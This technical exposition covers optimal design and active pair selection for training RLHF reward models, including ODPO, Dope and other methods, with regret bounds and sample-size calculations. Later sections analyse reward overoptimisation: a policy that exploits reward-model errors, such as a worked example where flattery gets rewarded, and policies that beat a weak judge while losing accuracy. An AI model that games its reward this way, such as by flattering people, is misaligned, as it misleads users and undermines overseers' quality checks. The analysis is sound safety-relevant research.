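An option is now a response to a particular prompt, and its utility is its reward. The features are the output of a language model's last hidden layer for that prompt and response. For Meta's Llama-3-8B, this output is a list of 4,096 numbers. The reward is a linear function of the features with unknown weights w\*.

People compare only responses to the same prompt. According to *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF*, typical datasets have between 1,000 and 100,000 prompts, with up to a few dozen responses each. With 10,000 prompts and 10 responses each, there are 450,000 pairs that people could compare, whereas allowing comparisons across prompts would raise the number to about 5 billion.

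The restriction is less harmful than it looks from these numbers, because all prompts share the same w\*. A duel on one prompt improves the estimates for every other prompt where the responses differ in similar ways. Any feature that depends only on the prompt cancels in the difference vector, so the features must combine prompt and response if a quality is to matter more on some prompts than on others. *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation* (Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues, 2024) combines them by multiplying every number that describes the prompt by every number that describes the response.

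Each prompt has its own best response, so phased elimination would keep a separate active set for each prompt. *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF* uses simple regret on the worst prompt, which is the most reward the learner loses on any prompt by choosing the response with the highest fitted reward. Identifying every best response exactly would be a poor goal, because the difference in reward between two responses to a prompt can be arbitrarily small.

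### One planned batch

The algorithm in that paper, ODPO, runs a single phase of phased elimination and skips the elimination step. It computes a nearly optimal design over all permitted pairs, gives each pair its share of the T duels under that design, rounded up, and sends all the duels to annotators in one batch. It then fits the weight vector once, with a small penalty on its length, and projects the result onto the unit ball if it lies outside.

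The regret bound takes two steps. Let a\* be the best response to some prompt and â the one with the highest fitted reward. Since ŵ·(a\* − â) ≤ 0, subtracting this term cannot lower the regret:

w\*·(a\* − â) ≤ (w\* − ŵ)·(a\* − â) ≤ ‖w\* − ŵ‖ in the V norm × ‖a\* − â‖ in the V⁻¹ norm.

By the Kiefer–Wolfowitz theorem, the last factor is at most about √(d/T). The other factor is at most 20 times a term of order √d, up to logarithms. Features and weights have length at most 1, so no reward difference exceeds 2 and no slope falls below 0.1, which accounts for a factor of 10. The projection accounts for the remaining 2. The expected simple regret is then at most

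30(d + 2)/√T · √log((4T + 1)/d^(1−1/d)) + 31/√T.

ODPO's projection keeps the fitted weights in a region where the slope bound holds, so it needs no burn-in to control a remainder. But its confidence bound has the extra factor √d that Jun and colleagues predicted for penalised fits. The constants are also so large that, with the two features of the running example, the bound falls below 2, the largest possible regret, only after about 50,000 duels.

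The paper also proves that, for d ≥ 16 features and T ≥ d² duels, any algorithm has a simple regret of at least d·e^(−5)/(4√T) for some pool and some weights. The rate follows from the same rough argument as the d√T bound on cumulative regret, with the result divided by T. Ignoring the logarithm, the upper and lower bounds scale the same way with d and T, but their constants differ by a factor of about 18,000.

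The rate d/√T is also too pessimistic for a realistic pool, because the worst case requires the number of pairs to grow exponentially with d. Since ODPO chooses all its pairs in advance, the fixed-design bound applies to its data once a burn-in condition holds. A union bound over 450,000 pairs then replaces a factor of √d with the square root of a logarithm. The resulting bound covers only pairs in the pool, whereas ODPO's own confidence bound also covers responses to new prompts.

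### Whole lists, single queries and settled pairs

Mukherjee and colleagues let people rank all K answers to a question. Their method, Dope, sets each question's share of the rankings. It replaces ‖z‖² for one pair with the sum of ‖z‖² over all pairs in a list. They prove a version of the Kiefer–Wolfowitz theorem for such sums, in which the smallest achievable maximum is again d. With two answers per question, Dope is the same as the earlier design.

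The goal is to put every list in the right order. For a pair whose rewards differ by Δ, the bound on the probability of a wrong order after n rankings is of the form

exp(−Δ²n/(CK⁴d) + d),

where C is a constant. It falls exponentially with n, but it says nothing until n exceeds CK⁴d²/Δ².

Mukherjee and colleagues tested Dope on 2,000 questions from Nectar, a dataset of answers written by language models, with five answers per question and 100 features. Dope needed 150 rankings to match the accuracy of the next best method with 500. On 2,000 questions from a dataset published by Anthropic, with two answers per question and 36 features, it needed 300 comparisons instead of 1,000. They simulated the rankings and comparisons from a linear model fitted to each dataset, so the linear assumption was true by construction. They left tests on the reward models of language models to future work.

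On Nectar, the next best method was Active Preference Optimization (APO), by Das and colleagues. On the Anthropic data, the methods that came closest to Dope were APO, random choice of questions and a simpler optimal design. For each duel, APO asks about the prompt and two responses whose reward difference is most uncertain, then refits before the next. In *Provably Efficient RLHF Pipeline*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2025) give its error bound as d/√(κT), up to logarithmic factors. They also report Das and colleagues' argument that the learner should choose prompts as well as responses, because the error may not shrink as the data grow if it draws prompts uniformly at random.

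Refitting after every answer takes total time of order T² log T. Li and colleagues replace the refit with a single step that uses only the newest answer and a running matrix of slope-weighted information. This reduces the total time to order T with the same error bound, and the learner no longer has to store old answers.

*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* questions whether simple regret is the right goal for a reward model. If a model identifies the best of three responses to a prompt but cannot order the other two, its simple regret is zero even though it has learned only part of what people prefer. The paper's algorithm therefore eliminates pairs instead of options. A pair leaves the active set once its fitted reward difference is far enough from zero to show which response is better. The algorithm can still use that pair in duels if it helps to measure the others.

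For a planner who knows the weights, ordering all four options in the running example takes only a third more duels than finding the winner, ignoring differences in slope. The planner would give a quarter of the duels to (1,1) v (0,0) and the rest to (1,0) v (0,1). The paper's own example has d separate features, all with weight 1 except the last, which has a small weight ε. An ordinary G-optimal approach measures every weight equally well, which takes about d/ε² duels. Concentrating on the weight that is still unsettled takes about d + 1/ε².

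Unlike phased elimination, this algorithm repeats all the questions from its main phases after settling every pair, then fits the reward model it outputs to the new answers alone. It does this because the fixed-design bound does not cover a fit to all the adaptively collected answers.

### Do chosen pairs beat random ones?

Li and colleagues trained reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 64,000 prompts in which GPT-4's scores determine the preferred response. Each method could select 6,400 labelled pairs. The table shows the share of held-out comparisons that the models predicted correctly, averaged over five runs.

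| How the weights were fitted | Random pairs | Most uncertain pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 69.5% | 69.8% |
| One step per answer | 69.0% | 70.4% |

With maximum likelihood, choosing pairs actively rather than at random gained 0.3 percentage points. If the reported spreads are standard deviations across runs, that is about one standard error, so it could easily be chance. With one-step updates, the gain was 1.5 points, or about five standard errors. Part of that gain comes from a weaker random baseline, since the best active method beat the best random one by only 0.9 points. The one-step method was also about three times as fast as maximum likelihood.

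Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, found larger benefits with a more varied pool. For each prompt, 30 open-weight models from 12 families wrote responses, and a large language model judged the selected pair. The researchers estimated uncertainty by training several small networks on the same frozen features and measuring how much their predictions differed. They compared selecting pairs at random, by fixed rules, by three existing dueling-bandit methods and by two new methods. The new methods did best overall, both for reward models and for language models fine-tuned on the data, and matched or beat earlier methods with as little as a sixth of the labels.

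Both new methods look for pairs with a large difference in quality. One draws two plausible reward functions at random and picks the best response under the first and the worst under the second. The other picks the pair with the largest plausible gap in quality. Late-phase elimination does the opposite and compares only close rivals. Choosing pairs with a large difference fits the earlier calculation that, along a single direction, a duel is most informative about the weights when the better option wins about 92% of the time. But Melikidze and colleagues based their choice on earlier evidence that fine-tuning works well on such pairs.

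*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a null result for active selection in online direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model directly on the choices, without a separate reward model. The experiments used four models with up to 7 billion parameters and prompts from two datasets, with 10,000 examples for each task. Several reward models and three versions of GPT-5 served as judges. The active method first chose the prompts on which the model's responses were most unpredictable, then the response pairs with the largest difference in the reward implied by the model's own probabilities.

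Choosing pairs this way did not consistently raise the trained model's win rate against the starting model, and each cycle of selecting pairs and updating the model took about 20 times as long as with random pairs. The clearest benefit came in training Gemma-2B, the most fragile model, for harmlessness. With random pairs, some runs collapsed and average accuracy on general benchmarks fell by 9.6 points with one judge and 12.4 with another, whereas with chosen pairs accuracy hardly changed.

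The two 2026 studies contradict each other less than they seem to. Oh and colleagues drew all candidates from the model being trained, so random pairs may already have covered the relevant directions evenly, as equal shares nearly did for the four options in the example. A pool drawn from thirty different models is more uneven, so a good selection rule can improve more on random selection. Oh and colleagues also tested only one active rule, which does not account for the directions that earlier data had covered. Their result is therefore weak evidence against optimal design.

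The language-model experiment by Deb and colleagues is closer to phased elimination, but it trains no reward model. A Qwen model with 27 billion parameters summarised 30 Wikipedia articles for a child, a humanities student and a domain expert, each at two lengths. The options were these six combinations of reader and length, not individual summaries. Another copy of the model acted as a humanities student who likes long summaries. It judged every pair of options 30 times per article, 15 times in each display order, and the algorithms drew their answers from the resulting 13,500 judgments. Most paired runs of the replicable algorithm matched throughout, so two teams using it would usually have collected answers on the same pairs. This was a far easier problem than fitting a reward model with thousands of features, because there were only six options and thousands of duels for each.

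None of these four studies collected new judgments from people. The judgments came from language models or reward models, which may be more consistent than a group of annotators who disagree with one another.

### With 4,096 features

Suppose a learner wants to run one phase on the pool of 450,000 pairs, with 4,096 features and a target error of ξ = 1/2. An error of that size can turn an even contest into a predicted 62% win. With δ = 0.05 divided equally among all pairs, the leading-term formula gives

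n = d · log(2/δ')/(2κ²ξ²) = 4,096 × 16.7/(2κ² × 0.25) ≈ 137,000/κ².

Li and colleagues measured 1/κ during training and found that it was about 172, with a spread of 85. A value of 172 corresponds to a pair in which the better response wins 99.4% of the time.

| Calculation | Duels |
|---|---|
| Leading term, κ = 1/172 | 4 billion |
| Leading term, κ = 0.157 as in the example | 5.5 million |
| Leading term, every duel evenly matched | 2.2 million |
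| Burn-in of Jun and colleagues, κ = 1/172 | 280 billion |
| Normal approximation, one difference at 95% confidence, every duel evenly matched | 250,000 |

Even with every favourable assumption, the last row requires 39 times as many labels as Li and colleagues used. ODPO's regret bound, which assumes a slope of at least 0.1, falls below 2 only after about 68 billion duels.

At 6,400 labels, even the basic fit fails. A 1965 theorem by Cover implies that when the number of duels is well below 2d, here 8,192, some weight vector almost certainly predicts every answer correctly, even if the answers were coin flips. The likelihood then has no maximum at any finite weight vector, so the confidence bounds for maximum likelihood do not apply, and the learned weights depend on a penalty, the starting weights or when training stops.

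Reward models nevertheless predict 70% of held-out comparisons correctly with this much data. One likely reason is that the features of real responses vary mostly along a few directions, so the effective number of features is much smaller than 4,096. Predicting typical pairs correctly is also a much weaker requirement than bounding the error on the worst-measured of 450,000 differences.

A planner can reduce the number of features. Mukherjee and colleagues used random projections to shorten descriptions from 768 numbers to 10 or 6 before combining questions with answers. Going from 4,096 features to 100 cuts the counts that are proportional to d by a factor of about 41. However, the reduction discards information, and more labels won't remove the error from the part of the reward that the remaining features cannot express.

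The design also changes form. An optimal design may need up to d(d + 1)/2 pairs, which is 8.4 million here and more than the pool contains. The learner needs at least 4,096 different pairs to cover every direction, so with a budget of 6,400 it cannot give hundreds of duels to each of a few pairs. It has to choose a set of pairs and ask about each one once, which is the batch problem for which Guo and colleagues developed their fast greedy methods.

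### Moving features and large batches

The theory treats the features as known and fixed, but training a reward model usually changes the whole network, including the last hidden layer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that design methods often rely on a local approximation to the reward model, and that the quality of this approximation has not been fully studied.

If training only rotates or stretches the feature space, without collapsing any direction, the V⁻¹ norm of each difference vector z stays the same and an optimal design remains optimal. A feature learned after the batch was planned can cause problems. In the running example, the first phase compares only (1,1) with (0,0) and (1,0) with (0,1). Suppose the network then learns the product of the two features as a third feature. The two difference vectors become (1,1,1) and (1,−1,0), which span only two of the three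 dimensions. The difference between (1,1) and (1,0) becomes (0,1,1), which lies outside their span, so no number of duels from the first phase can determine the utility difference between these two items in the new model.

One remedy is to freeze the network while collecting data, as Melikidze and colleagues do for their uncertainty estimates. Another is to recompute all features after each batch and use them to plan the next batch. But the recomputed features depend on the earlier answers, so the fixed-design guarantee no longer applies to a fit that reuses those answers.

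The method suits large batches. Three phases of 5,000, 20,000 and 80,000 labels would keep the usual fourfold growth and need only three rounds of labelling. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies the same idea to pairs of trajectories, which are records of an agent's behaviour. Its algorithm collects a batch of unlabelled pairs, then selects queries by D-optimal design and sends them out in parallel. It stops when the determinant of the information matrix reaches the value that labelling every pair once would have given.

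Phased elimination guarantees that the best option on a fixed list survives, but the language model and its responses usually change between batches. If each batch contains new responses, the old active sets no longer matter, and only the fitted weights carry over.

### Where the policy goes after training

The most serious difference is that phased elimination recommends an option from the list it has tested, whereas the policy in RLHF can produce any text. Training pushes the policy towards whatever the reward model scores highest.

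Training a model to maximize the fitted reward favors responses whose reward is overestimated. If 1,000 responses are equally good and their fitted rewards have independent, normally distributed errors, the highest-scoring response is overrated by about 3.2 standard errors on average. Training searches far more than 1,000 responses, and it can shift the model toward responses that differ in ways people never compared.

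Suppose the responses in the running example can also flatter the reader, which people dislike, with a true weight of −0.5. The compared responses hardly differed in flattery, so the design matrix V has an entry of only 10 for this feature. With slopes of about 0.2, the standard error of its weight is about 0.7. An upward error of that size gives a fitted weight of +0.2. If the other two weights are correct, the reward model gives (1,1) with two units of flattery a score of 1.6, although its true reward is 0.2, and ranks it above (1,1) without flattery, which scores 1.2.

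Oh and colleagues observed an extreme case of training against a weak judge. When DeBERTa, a comparatively small model, judged the responses, the trained policies often won more than 90% of comparisons against their starting point while their accuracy on general benchmarks fell by more than 10 points.

Elimination can make this problem worse because it stops measuring the directions in which only the discarded options differ. In a typical run of the example, phase 1 has 998 duels on the two diagonals, and phase 2 has 2,351 on (1,1) against (1,0). Pooling all the answers gives a V with entries 998 and 3,349. If all 3,349 duels had followed the first phase's design, both entries would be 3,349. Compared with that design, elimination measures the second weight no better and leaves 1.8 times as much error in the first. Phase 2 alone provides no data on the first feature, so a reward model fitted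 only to that phase with a small penalty on the weights would set the first weight to zero and rate (0,1) as highly as (1,1).

No selection rule can make up for a pool that lacks the necessary variety. *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF* shows this with an example in which prompts arrive one at a time. On every prompt but the last, the two responses differ only in the first feature. On the last, they differ only in the second, which is the one people care about. The learner therefore gets only one duel on the second feature, and the better response wins it 88% of the time. If both directions of preference are equally likely beforehand, the learner has at least a 12% chance of choosing wrongly, however many earlier duels it held.

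### Pessimism

Zhu and colleagues studied in 2023 what to do with a dataset that one cannot extend. Their answer, as Li and colleagues present it, is to choose the policy with the best guaranteed reward instead of the best estimated one. Let f(π) be the average feature vector of the responses that policy π gives, and let v be a reference vector, such as the average for the starting model. The pessimistic choice maximises

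(f(π) − v)·ŵ − β · ‖f(π) − v‖ in the V⁻¹ norm,

where β is wide enough for the confidence bound to hold. In the flattery example, a penalty of two standard errors would subtract about 2.8 from an apparent gain of 0.4, and the policy would stay with plain (1,1).

To see what this guarantees, call the expression above the score of π. When the confidence bound holds, the true advantage of any policy over the reference is at least its score, and exceeds it by at most 2β‖f(π) − v‖. Let π\* be the best policy and π̂ the pessimistic choice. Then

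true advantage of π̂ ≥ score of π̂ ≥ score of π\* ≥ true advantage of π\* − 2β‖f(π\*) − v‖.

The loss therefore depends only on how well the data measure the difference between the best policy and the reference. Poor coverage elsewhere does not increase the loss, because the penalty keeps the policy away from poorly covered areas.

This weakens the argument against elimination, which concentrates on good responses, but the data must also connect those responses to the reference. If every late duel compares two excellent responses, the duels provide little information about how much better either is than a typical response from the starting model. The choice of the reference v can change which policy is chosen, although Li and colleagues say it does not. For example, with one feature, two policies whose values are 0 and 1, and a fitted weight smaller than its margin of error, the pessimistic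 choice is whichever policy serves as the reference.

The proven penalty is also too large to use directly. Zhu and colleagues' β is of order √d/κ, which Li and colleagues improve to √(d/κ). With 4,096 features and κ = 1/172, even the smaller value is about 840, ignoring constants and logarithms. After 6,400 well-chosen duels, the norm of the worst-measured difference would be about 0.8, so the penalty would be around 670 units of reward, which is large enough that a policy under it would never leave the reference.

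Standard RLHF uses a cruder safeguard, a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new policy and the starting model. The penalty keeps the policy from moving too far, but it does not account for how many comparisons people have made along each direction.

### How far to narrow

Despite these risks, there are good reasons to concentrate on the leading responses. Late in training, a good policy produces mostly good responses, and the reward model has to tell them apart. Comparisons between weak responses help much less at that stage. In the running example, elimination did not improve accuracy because long difference vectors happened to measure the top pair equally well. With many features, the gain can be large. In the earlier problem with 20 features, a design for the top two options needed a twentieth as many duels.

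Concentrating on good responses also matters when users, rather than paid annotators, make the comparisons. Li and colleagues treat deployment as a separate stage in which both responses shown to a user should be good. For this stage they use a version of MaxInP, which compares only responses that could still be the best.

Narrowing is safer if, after each round of training, the learner collects comparisons on responses from the current policy instead of shrinking a fixed list. These responses may include some that exploit errors in the reward model. If the model gives flattery too much weight, for example, annotators can reject the flattering responses, and the next fit corrects the weight. Li and colleagues cite the Claude and Llama 2 projects as evidence that repeating these rounds can improve performance significantly. However, the correction comes only after the policy has gone wrong,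 and only if the annotators can recognise the fault.

The best balance depends on the final policy, which most design criteria do not measure. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) notes that earlier optimal designs mainly aimed at learning preferences or reward models, and instead studies how dividing the budget among pairs affects performance after training.

A simple compromise is to reserve part of every batch for the whole pool. Suppose a quarter of the duels follow an optimal design for all permitted pairs and the rest follow the design for the surviving pairs. The largest uncertainty over the whole pool, measured in the V⁻¹ norm, is then at most twice what it would be if every duel followed the first design. Among the surviving pairs, it is at most about 15% larger than if every duel followed the second.
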